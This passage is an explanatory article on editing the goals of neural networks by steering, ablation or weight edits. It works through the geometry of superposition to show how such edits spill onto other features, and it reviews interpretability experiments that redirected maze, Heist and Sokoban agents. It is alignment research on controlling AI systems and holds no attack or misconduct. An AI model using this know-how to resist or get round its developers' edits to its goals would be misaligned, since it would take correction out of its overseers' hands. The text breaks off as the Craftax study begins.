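# Collateral damage from editing goals stored in superposition

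## What does it mean to edit a goal inside a neural network?

Goal editing is a proposed way of controlling an AI system. Engineers would find whatever inside its neural network determines what it pursues and change that directly, instead of retraining the system with new rewards or examples. The proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It relies on interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Networks seem to store many unrelated things in the same space, so editing a goal might also change skills, beliefs or habits that nobody meant to change.

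### How networks store what they represent

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on a list of numbers. The weights are the parameters of that arithmetic, which are set by training and stay fixed while the network runs. The activations are the intermediate results for a particular input, so they change with the input. A list of activations is also a vector, a point in what researchers call activation space, which has one dimension for each entry in the list.

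Large language models are transformers, a type of network in which the layers share one running list of activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It starts as a vector for the current word or word fragment. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back, and that output stays there unless another layer deletes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons use it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and as many neurons in later layers read from it. Every later layer can therefore read anything an editor adds to the stream, even if that layer has nothing to do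 with goals.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own processing, that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues model each feature as a direction in activation space in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). If several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A later layer can read a feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction.

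Three dimensions have room for three directions at right angles. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Here every overlap is zero, so a change along one direction doesn't affect the readouts of the other two. A fourth direction must have a positive or negative overlap with at least one of the others. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a lower limit for the damage. With ν directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is at least √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))). For six features in three dimensions, that is √(3/15), or about 0.447. The six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron reach this limit, and each overlaps equally with all the rest. An octahedron also holds six features, but in opposite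 pairs, so each feature has an overlap of −1 with its partner and zero with the other four. An edit to one feature would disturb five others slightly in the icosahedron, and one other completely in the octahedron.

Features can overlap less in a space with more dimensions. When features far outnumber dimensions, the lower limit on their largest overlap approaches 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.016. The number of directions that fit with only a small overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

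Even a small overlap between two features causes interference, meaning that when one is active, the readout of the other shifts. This usually does little harm because most features are rarely active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features that were always active and only two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of inputs are both active on only one input in ten thousand, and a threshold after the readout can set small false signals to zero. An edit may make interference much more frequent, since it can hold a rare feature active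 on every input.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later evidence is stronger for the existence of superposition than for its geometry. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined. A model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and word fragments), as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

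None of this is specific to goals, and the toy networks suggest that some goals would be less affected. When the researchers made one of five features active more often, the directions of the other four moved away from it. A goal that guides every step an agent takes is always active, so a network might represent it in a direction that overlaps little with others. A goal that is active only when a user asks for it is much more like the rare features that end up sharing space. This extrapolates from networks with a handful of features and assumes that a goal is a feature.

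### What a goal could be

Goal content is whatever in a system's activations or weights determines which outcomes its behaviour aims at. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain that a goal, unlike a habit, combines with knowledge of the world to direct behaviour. In the classic test, an experimenter moves the water in a rat's maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old spot has a goal rather than a habit. Suppose training has produced an agent that collects coal in a mining game, and it passes the same kind of test by finding its way to coal in mines it has never seen. Its goal content could still take quite different forms.

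A network's goal might be an explicit target. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". In a coal-mining AI of this kind, one stored item represents coal, and a planner reads it. Joe Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, calls the item a "goal slot" and everything that serves it, from the world model to the reasoning about means, a "goal-pursuing engine". Editing the goal would mean changing what the slot holds without changing the engine.

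Alternatively, the miner might have drives that are each active only in certain contexts. Shard theory, a research programme on how trained agents come to have values, starts from this assumption. Udell and Noosphere89, in the Alignment Forum's entry on the theory, call such drives shards and describe them as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". Seeing a black seam would activate one drive that moves the miner closer, and seeing a cave mouth might activate another that sends it inside. Because coal would not be represented as a goal in one central place, an editor would have to find and change every drive that favours coal, without changing the one that keeps the miner out of lava.

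The preference might instead be spread through the weights, with no component that corresponds to wanting coal. The agent's reflexes and the things it notices would together lead it to coal, and the same weights would also make it a competent miner. Carlsmith illustrates this mixture with two equally clever and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better because Bob's compassion slows him down, so Bob's values and abilities are partly the same thing. Carlsmith thinks the difference between clean and messy cases is a matter of degree, and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

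*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either by watching behaviour or by probing internal states. If this is right, a network's "goal" is partly the observer's description of it. That would make it harder to say what an edit has changed the goal to, but we could still check whether the edited miner can dig.

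### Retargeting the search

The best-known plan for editing goals assumes an explicit target. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that good enough interpretability tools would make most elaborate alignment schemes unnecessary, because one could "just retarget the search". He made two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which, as *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2023) summarises it, holds that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If so, an AI system will contain some concept that humans would be content to see it pursue, such as "what the user intends". The second is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the system that can work towards any target it receives.

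The procedure has three steps: find the internal concept, find the search process, and then rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept. Wentworth thought engineers might have to write the target in the system's internal language instead of finding it ready-made, and would probably have to repeat the retargeting throughout training. He claimed that the method removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that training instils a different objective from the one the developers meant to train in. But he did not think it robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Some commenters on his post doubted that the systems that matter will contain such a search at all.

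Retargeting in this sense means editing a system's goal content to change what it pursues while leaving its abilities unchanged. The third step therefore needs an edit that affects only the goal. Neither assumption guarantees one, because both concern what the network contains and leave open how it is stored. A miner could have a good concept of iron and a general planner, but the direction that holds the planner's target could still overlap with directions that encode the miner's position or its skill with a pick. Writing "iron" into the target would then disturb those too.

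The edit must be precise even without superposition. A planner breaks a large problem into smaller ones and calls itself on each, so it may search for a ladder while trying to get coal. Wentworth clarified in the discussion that only the "outermost call" should get the new target. If the edit made iron the target of every call, the miner would be unable to fetch a ladder.

### Ways to make the edit

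Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, at a strength the operator sets, and its effect ends when the operator stops adding it. Ablation removes a feature or direction from the activations, typically by subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along it. A weight edit changes the model's parameters to alter one item of content, and it lasts until someone reverses it.

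Superposition also affects weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study "weight superposition", which they consider a central obstacle to reasoning about a model as a whole instead of one example at a time. A weight edit has to hold for every future input, so planning one requires reasoning about the whole model.

Steering and ablation both require a direction, and many researchers get theirs from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Because only a few directions can be active at a time, each tends to represent something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. An SAE helps researchers find and name overlapping features, but the features still overlap inside the model. If the model stores two features 80 degrees apart, they are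 still 80 degrees apart when someone edits one of them.

### Which changes count as damage

Changing a network's goal should change much of its behavior. If engineers retarget the miner from coal to iron, it should walk to different places and pass coal seams without stopping. It may also pick up a harder tool, because it has already learned that iron requires one. These changes follow from the new goal and the old knowledge. If the miner also forgot how to dig, that would be collateral damage, which is any change an edit causes that is neither the edit's aim nor a proper consequence of that aim.

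The natural comparison for the edited miner is an imaginary agent with the same knowledge and skills that had wanted iron from the start. If the edited miner digs clumsily or wanders into lava, the edit has caused collateral damage. If it still drifts towards coal, the edit has failed to fully change its goal, which is a different fault. But if the goal is iron bars and the furnace burns coal, the imaginary agent would still mine coal as fuel. An edit that wiped out the miner's concept of coal would therefore cause collateral damage, though it would look completely successful until the miner needed to fuel the furnace.

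Combined goals need similar care. Abel and Ho describe a rat that in one case wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and in another wants the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both small ones, but a rat that wanted all three would make the detours. An evaluator who makes the miner want iron as well as coal cannot work out the right behaviour by averaging two old routes.

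We also can't judge how much a goal or skill has changed by the size of the internal change. Abel and Ho point out that doubling every value in a utility function, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the preferences it expresses the same. Large changes to stored numbers can therefore leave a goal untouched. A small change can also be enough to break a skill.

The standard is clearest for a system with an explicit target and becomes less clear as values and abilities merge. If someone edited away Bob's compassion and he became faster at caging animals, his ability would have changed as a direct result of his new values. For a network whose values and abilities have merged in this way, there may be no fact about what "the same skills with a different goal" would look like.

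Superposition is only one possible cause of collateral damage. Two features can also be structurally coupled, either because they go together in the data or because the network computes one from the other. Suppose the miner's network computes "dig now" from "coal ahead". Ablating "coal ahead" will then stop the digging even if the two directions are at right angles. If the directions overlap but neither feature is computed from the other, the same ablation can still weaken the digging through interference. An experimenter who sees only that the miner has stopped digging cannot tell which caused it.

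## How does changing one superposed feature disturb the others?

Simple geometry determines how much an edit to one feature interferes with the others. Later layers can tolerate small amounts of interference, but an edit can easily be strong enough to cause more than that.

### How an edit reaches other features

Take a layer with d dimensions that represents m features. Feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is a vector of length 1, and a strength xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector h is the sum

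h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ.

A later layer reads feature j by taking the dot product of h and wⱼ: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product is their overlap. The readout of feature j is therefore

xⱼ + Σ xᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over every feature except j. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call xⱼ the signal and the sum cross-talk. Suppose feature j is absent and three other features are active at strength 1, with overlaps of 0.1, 0.05 and −0.08. The readout should be 0, but it is 0.07.

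When an editor adds a direction g at strength a, h becomes h + ag. The readout of feature j becomes (wⱼ · h) + a(wⱼ · g), so it shifts by a times the overlap between the two directions. If the overlap is 0.1 and a is 4, the shift is 0.4. The shift is the same on every input because neither a nor the overlap depends on the input. If g stands for iron as a target in the mining agent and feature j stands for nearby lava, the edited miner would behave as though a little lava were always nearby. If the overlap were −0.1, the same edit would cancel part of the signal that real lava produces.

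*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to explain why SAE features with close neighbours tended to need less steering to make a model refuse requests. On this account, if the neighbours also promote refusal, they add to the steering effect.

More generally, any edit that adds a vector δ to the activations shifts feature j's readout by δ · wⱼ. For instance, *Angular Steering* (2025) proposes rotating the activation vector within a two-dimensional plane. This leaves the vector's component perpendicular to the plane unchanged, but the readout of a feature whose direction lies partly in the plane will still shift.

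All this assumes that the editor has the right direction, g. Editors often estimate g by comparing activations on two sets of example texts, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other features that occur along with the target may contaminate the estimate. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.3 with an unwanted feature, that feature shifts by 0.3a, however well the network separates it from the target.

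### The minimum total overlap

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines collateral damage as the average squared change along the features that the editor did not target. Squaring the changes prevents positive and negative shifts from cancelling out and hiding the damage. When the editor adds g at strength a, the squared shifts of the other features sum to a² times the sum of their squared overlaps with g.

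That sum has a minimum, which depends only on m and d. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, give a short proof. Write all the overlaps in a table with m rows and m columns, so that row i and column j hold the overlap between features i and j. The diagonal holds m ones, since each direction has an overlap of 1 with itself. Three facts about the table's eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how much it stretches space in its main directions, complete the argument:

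- The eigenvalues sum to the same total as the diagonal, which is m.
- At most d of them differ from zero, because all the directions lie in a d-dimensional space. None is negative.
- Their squares sum to the same total as the squares of all the entries in the table.

If d numbers sum to m, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to m/d. It is then d × (m/d)², or m²/d. The squares of all the entries must therefore sum to at least m²/d. Taking away the m ones on the diagonal leaves m²/d − m, and dividing by the number of features gives the minimum for an average feature:

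average sum of squared overlaps ≥ m/d − 1.

For six unit-length features in three dimensions, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others is at least 1 on average. An icosahedral arrangement reaches this minimum with five overlaps of magnitude 0.447 per feature, each of which squares to 0.2. An octahedral arrangement reaches it with a single nonzero overlap of −1 per feature.

A more realistic layer might have 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features. Random directions there typically overlap by only about 0.016, so adding one feature at strength 1 would barely move any other readout. But these small shifts add up across the 99,999 other readouts. For an average feature, the squared overlaps sum to at least 100,000/4,096 − 1, or about 23.4. The vector of all these shifts therefore has a length of at least √23.4, or about 4.8 times the size of the intended change.

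The minimum damage could consist of nearly 100,000 tiny shifts or a few large ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one set of perpendicular directions is used several times for different features. This arrangement reaches the minimum exactly, yet each feature shares its direction with several others, so an edit to one changes those others just as strongly.

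A later layer could also tilt its readout of feature j away from the features that interfere most, instead of reading along wⱼ itself. Borobia and colleagues prove that this cannot bring the average sum of squared cross-talk below the minimum of m/d − 1, as long as each readout is linear and responds to its own feature at full strength. The network needs something nonlinear to go lower.

### How a network filters out interference

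The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show how a nonlinear step helps. Each network compresses a list x of feature strengths and then estimates it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions, so Wx is the activation vector and WᵀWx is the list of linear readouts. The bias b contains one learned number per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training pushes x′ toward x, with more weight on the more important features.

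Without the ReLU, the network used its dimensions for the most important features and dropped the rest. Storing an extra feature would have improved the estimate of that feature, but the overlaps would have worsened the others by more. The ReLU changes this trade-off when features are rarely active. If only one feature is active, the ReLU sets any negative interference in the other readouts to zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference by pulling it below zero before the ReLU is applied. The bias also weakens genuine signals, and the trained networks compensated by lengthening the feature directions slightly.

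The filter works only while interference stays smaller than the signals it has to let through. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove how many features can be active at once before that fails, for features that are either off or on at strength 1. In their example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and any two overlap by either 1/7 or −1/7. With up to three features active, an absent feature has a readout of at most 3/7 and a present one has a readout of at least 5/7, so a threshold of 4/7 always separates them. With more than three, some combinations will cause errors, but many won't. In the paper's illustration, a threshold of 6/7 correctly recovered six active features.

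An edit can have a strength greater than 1. Suppose nothing else is active in this network and an editor adds one direction at strength 3. Every other readout is then 3/7 or −3/7, and the filter removes all of them. At strength 5, the readouts are 5/7 and −5/7, and every feature with a positive overlap passes the threshold. The 50 directions in this arrangement sum to zero, so each has a positive overlap with 21 others. The edit therefore has no visible side effects up to strength 4, but just above it 21 unrelated features switch on together, which an evaluator who tested only weaker edits would miss.

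For larger networks, Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that the filter can handle on the order of √d active features if it has to work for every combination. If the active features are a random selection and the directions are well spread, it can handle many more, on the order of d/log m. Training exposes a network mostly to ordinary combinations, so its filter may work well in use but fail on an unusual one.

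### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their smallest networks is simple enough to trace the full effect of an edit. Its five features are unit directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order. Neighbours have an overlap of cos 72°, or 0.309, and features two steps apart have an overlap of cos 144°, or −0.809. Each feature's squared overlaps with the other four sum to 1.5, which is the minimum, 5/2 − 1. With every bias set to −0.35, a feature counts as active for a later layer only if its linear readout is above 0.35.

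Suppose feature 3 is active at strength 1 and the rest are absent. Its neighbours, features 2 and 4, have readouts of 0.309, just low enough for the filter to remove. The output correctly contains only feature 3.

Now the editor adds feature 1 at strength 1. The directions of features 1 and 3 lie on either side of feature 2, and their sum is 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. The readouts of features 1 and 3 are both 0.191, below the threshold, while the readout of feature 2 is 0.618, above it. Later layers therefore miss both feature 3, which was in the input, and feature 1, which the editor added, and respond to feature 2, which came from neither.

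| What the editor does while only feature 3 is active | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Read as active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 3 |
| Adds feature 1 at strength 1 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Projects out feature 1 | 0 | 0.559 | 0.3455 | −0.3455 | −0.559 | 2 |
| Subtracts feature 1's true strength, which is 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 3 |

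A weaker edit would not have helped, because the side effects appear before the intended effect. As the edit strength increases from zero, feature 2 switches on at about 0.13, feature 3 disappears at about 0.80, and feature 1 registers only at about 1.16. Feature 1 comes last because feature 3 was already pushing its readout far below zero, and the edit must first bring that readout back up to zero.

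Reading the activations differently would not fix this, because the edited vector is identical to the one the network produces when feature 2 alone is active at strength 0.618. The unedited network makes the same mistake on the few inputs where features 1 and 3 occur together. Adding feature 1 to every input causes the mistake whenever feature 3 is active.

### Removing a feature that is not there

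Ablation might seem safer than addition, especially when the unwanted feature is absent and there is nothing to remove. In the pentagon it does almost as much damage. The usual method, projecting out the direction g, turns h into

h − (g · h)g.

The projection subtracts g · h, the linear readout of the target feature, which combines the target's own strength with cross-talk from every other active feature. When feature 3 is active and feature 1 is absent, the readout of feature 1 is −0.809. Subtracting this negative amount adds feature 1's direction at strength 0.809. Feature 3's readout then falls from 1 to 0.3455 and the filter turns it off, while feature 2's readout rises to 0.559 and feature 2 turns on.

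Feature 3 misses the threshold by only 0.0045, so a bias of −0.34 would have left it slightly active. But it would still have lost about two thirds of its readout, and feature 2 would still have switched on.

Projection also gives this result if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1. The projection leaves the same vector whatever the strength of feature 1, and later layers detect feature 2.

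Suppose the editor instead subtracts feature 1's direction multiplied by its true strength, x₁. If feature 1 is absent, x₁ is zero and nothing changes. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, the subtraction leaves exactly the direction of feature 3, and later layers read it correctly. In general, this edit leaves the activations as they would have been if the feature had never been active, so it removes the interference the feature was causing and adds none.

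However, the editor has to know x₁ to subtract it. An SAE can provide an estimate, but the subtraction is only as precise as that estimate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard SAE computes each feature's strength by taking a linear readout, adding a bias and applying a ReLU, which is the same filter the toy networks use. In the pentagon, this filter would correctly give zero for feature 1 when only feature 3 is active. It would also give zero when both are active, because the readout is then only 0.191, so the editor would fail to remove feature 1.

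Some editing methods steer away from a feature by subtracting its direction at a fixed strength, whether or not the feature is active. Subtracting feature 1 at strength 1 while feature 3 is active raises feature 3's readout to 1.809 and switches on feature 4 at 1.118. The overlap of −0.809 between features 1 and 4 was harmless in normal use because it only pushed an absent feature further below zero. Subtracting feature 1 reverses the sign of this effect, so the same overlap raises feature 4's readout by 0.809.

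### Why large models are less extreme

The pentagon has overlaps of up to 0.809 because it has only two dimensions. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.016, roughly fifty times smaller, so projecting out an absent feature does very little. If 25 other features are active at strength 1, the readout of the absent one will typically be around 0.08, and removing that much of its direction shifts a typical third feature by 0.08 × 0.016, or about 0.001.

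Adding a feature is also much safer, as long as the edit isn't too strong. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the typical interference from k active features in d dimensions as √(k/d), because contributions with random signs largely cancel. The interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so an edit of strength a causes as much interference as a² ordinary features at strength 1. With 25 features already active in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference in a readout becomes √((25 + a²)/4,096).

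If the 100,000 directions are random and the biases are again −0.35, the bell curve gives the approximate number of absent features that will pass the filter by accident:

| Strength of the edit | Typical interference | Absent features read as active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 | 0.080 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 0.110 | about 80 |
| 10 | 0.175 | about 2,300 |
| 20 | 0.322 | about 14,000 |

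The edit has practically no side effects at the strength of a normal feature, but at ten times that strength it produces thousands of false signals, even though no single overlap is large. Nearly all of the 25 genuine features stay above the threshold throughout, so the damage here consists of false signals. In the pentagon, genuine features also disappeared.

Trained language models behave as if they contained some filter of this kind. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the activations in an early layer of six open models by small angles and measured the change near the output. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect grew sharply once the angle was large enough. This happened at smaller angles for rotations towards a single candidate feature, such as the difference between texts about men and women, than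 for rotations towards an even mixture of two. One would expect this if the models suppress interference while letting real features pass. Such a filter may help an editor, since it would let through a moderate edit along a feature direction but block most of the spillover. The experiment did not test whether the models suppress the false features in particular.

However, real features probably don't have random directions. Liu and colleagues argue that only a limited number of directions can keep their overlaps near 1/√d. In the best arrangements they consider, the limit is roughly d²/2, or about 8 million for 4,096 dimensions. If a model has more features than that, some must overlap more, and in their toy models these are the weakly represented features.

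Which features occur together also affects how a network arranges them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten features that always occurred together within their set. The network stored the features within each set at nearly right angles, so they hardly interfered with each other. For 20 features in ten dimensions, the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others must average at least 1. If the features within each set are exactly perpendicular, all of that overlap falls between the sets, and at the minimum a typical overlap between features from different sets is about 0.32. When features never occurred together, the networks tended to put them in opposite directions. Olah and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two sets of 100 features that were never active at the same time. Overlaps between the sets varied more than overlaps within them,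 and some were large and negative.

Editing a goal may well activate combinations of features that never occurred together in training. Suppose a miner has learned to gather wood in forests and dig for coal in caves, and has never needed wood underground. If its network has a feature for wood as a target, training may have done little to separate that feature's direction from those of cave features such as nearby lava. An engineer who makes the miner want wood everywhere will activate the wood feature in caves too, where its overlaps with other active features could be far larger than typical. Even at normal strength, it might then mask the lava feature. This extrapolates from toy networks, but it suggests that the figures for random directions could be too optimistic for goals.

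The interference also depends on whether the goal is a single direction or many. If it is a single direction, the calculations apply unchanged. If the miner has 100 separate drives that favour coal, an editor might have to change 100 directions. Changing them all at once, each at strength 1, would cause about as much interference as changing a single direction at strength 10. If the editor could change each drive only in the contexts where it is active, few of the changes would coincide and the interference would be much smaller.

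## Do trained agents store their goals where an edit can reach them?

Whether an editor has to change one direction or many depends on how trained agents store their goals. Researchers have looked for goals inside a handful of agents, mostly small networks that play simple games, and tried to change what they found. They could partly redirect most of these agents, but no researcher found a single target that an editor could simply replace.

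### Redundant, distributed and superposed goals

A goal is redundant if the network holds several complete copies of it. If an editor changes one copy of the miner's target from coal to iron, the other copies will still lead the miner to coal. A goal is distributed if the network stores it in pieces that only work together, so changing one piece has little effect. A goal is superposed if its directions overlap with those of other features, so an editor can reach it but will also disturb those features.

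A goal can be redundant, distributed, and stored in superposition at the same time. Redundancy and distribution make small edits fail, which tempts editors to make larger ones, and superposition makes larger edits more harmful.

An experimenter can test whether a goal is stored redundantly or distributed by disabling every part of it except one. The agent would still pursue the goal if the remaining part were a full copy, but not if it were only a piece of a distributed goal. To learn whether the goal is superposed, the experimenter has to find the feature directions and measure the angles between them, since neither result would show this.

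### A maze network that tracks cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Predictions based on three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes split were right in 82.4% of mazes, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, each active in certain situations, much like the drives that shard theory describes.

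About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels of 16 × 16, or 32,768 activations in all. Each channel is a grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By looking at the grids, the researchers found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location. They then set a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5, as if there were cheese at the matching spot. The network often went to that spot instead of the real cheese, but sometimes it didn't, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese.

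To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the network was to take each step of the shortest path to a chosen square. This probability averaged 0.647 over all the squares in 13 × 13 mazes when they edited one channel, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found. They describe the goal as both redundant and distributed. The small gain from editing ten more channels is evidence of redundancy.

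The researchers also used different strengths, changing the single channel by 5.5 but each channel by only 1 when they edited all 11. If every channel acts along its own unrelated direction, typical interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, which is about 30 for the single-channel edit and 11 for the wider one. The wider edit should therefore have disturbed other features less, even though it worked slightly better. If a goal is stored in several places, small changes to every copy may be safer than one large change. This is only a prediction from the geometry, because the researchers chose both strengths for their effect on the agent's route, not for their side effects.

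Mini and colleagues also tested whether the 11 channels hold anything besides the location of the cheese. They replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely action changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels held only the cheese's location, the second kind of swap should never have changed the action. The 11% suggests that they also carry other information that later layers use, perhaps about the walls.

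In a control experiment, swapping the 11 cheese channels with those from another maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese could be anywhere, and by 0.88% when it was in the same place, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by about 0.6%. Most of the effect of swapping the cheese channels therefore occurs even when the cheese doesn't move. The researchers note that they may have picked channels with an unusually large effect on actions in general. In either case, overwriting these channels will replace more than the goal.

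This is not yet evidence of superposition. Suppose a network has two channels and two features. One feature raises both channels equally, while the other raises the first channel and lowers the second by the same amount. Each channel then carries both features, but the features' directions are at right angles. Editing one channel would disturb both features, whereas an edit along either feature's direction would leave the other unchanged. The maze network's channels may be mixed in this way.

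These edits may not even have changed a goal. The researchers computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it usually made the network act as though there were no cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original spot. The edit therefore seems to change the network's perception of where the cheese is, not how strongly it pursues cheese. Similarly, making the miner see coal in an empty tunnel could lure it there without changing its goal of getting coal.

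A second vector is more likely to have changed a goal. Adding it made the network head for the top right corner more often, and the researchers think it raises the priority of getting there. When they added this corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, they got both effects, and were surprised that the edits did not interfere destructively. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it seek the corner less.

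### Several goals in the same channels

An agent with several goals may use the same channels for all of them. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a small network that plays a maze game called Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, but at a different level for each, and no set of channels stood for a particular key.

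This suggested a very crude edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In a maze without locks, the unedited agent went for the blue key 93% of the time. With 4.8 added in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time, and with 5.8 subtracted, it went for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around, though at the largest offsets it more often failed to collect anything.

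According to the post, adding a positive number to all the activations might work because it makes them look like those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. Places that the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects each object. As with the cheese, the edit may have changed the agent's representation of the game without changing its goals.

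The shared channels could have been a sign of superposition, with separate features for each key packed into the same space. The thesis tested this with SAEs, which should have separated such features. But individual SAE features could also redirect the agent towards several different objects, depending on the feature's level. The post concludes that the sharing is a real property of the network. If so, the keys are different settings of one shared quantity, and an editor can change the setting but has no "blue key" feature to remove.

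This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether goals are superposed, and it is weak evidence that they are not. An SAE can fail to separate distinct features. Most of the successful edits to single channels or SAE features also needed activations above the 99.9th percentile of normal values, so these edits may not reflect how the network usually chooses a target.

### Editing a plan without changing its goal

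Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations using one direction in activation space for each possible answer. The probes could use a layer's 32 activations for a square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it.

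Together, these predictions form a plan for the whole board. The agent extends the plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and often revises it when a route turns out to be blocked. Its plans become more accurate when it has extra time before its first move. Because of this behavior, the agent provides the best evidence among these agents for the kind of internal search that *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes to retarget.

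The researchers edited the plan by adding the probes' directions to the activations for particular squares. In 200 levels, they tried to make the agent walk a longer route than necessary, and in another 200, to make it push a box along a longer route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent also solved the level, so the successful edits left the agent able to finish. Depending on which layer they edited, they succeeded in 90–99% of the walking levels and 56–81% of the pushing levels. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 28–34% of the walking levels and 4–32% of the pushing levels.

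All three layers represent the plan, but editing any one was usually enough to change it. Copies elsewhere in a network therefore don't always protect content from an edit. The layers in this agent may refine the same plan in turn, so that a change in one carries over to the others.

These edits changed only the agent's route; its goal was still to get every box onto a target. The experiment shows that an editor can make precise changes to goal-directed behaviour in a small network, which is encouraging for retargeting, but it does not show where the agent stores its goal.

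### Goals in the weights

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to retarget a trained agent, inspired by Wentworth's proposal. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It had learned to gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. These tasks build on one another and draw on the same skills, which could have made training more likely to produce a general planner with a replaceable target.

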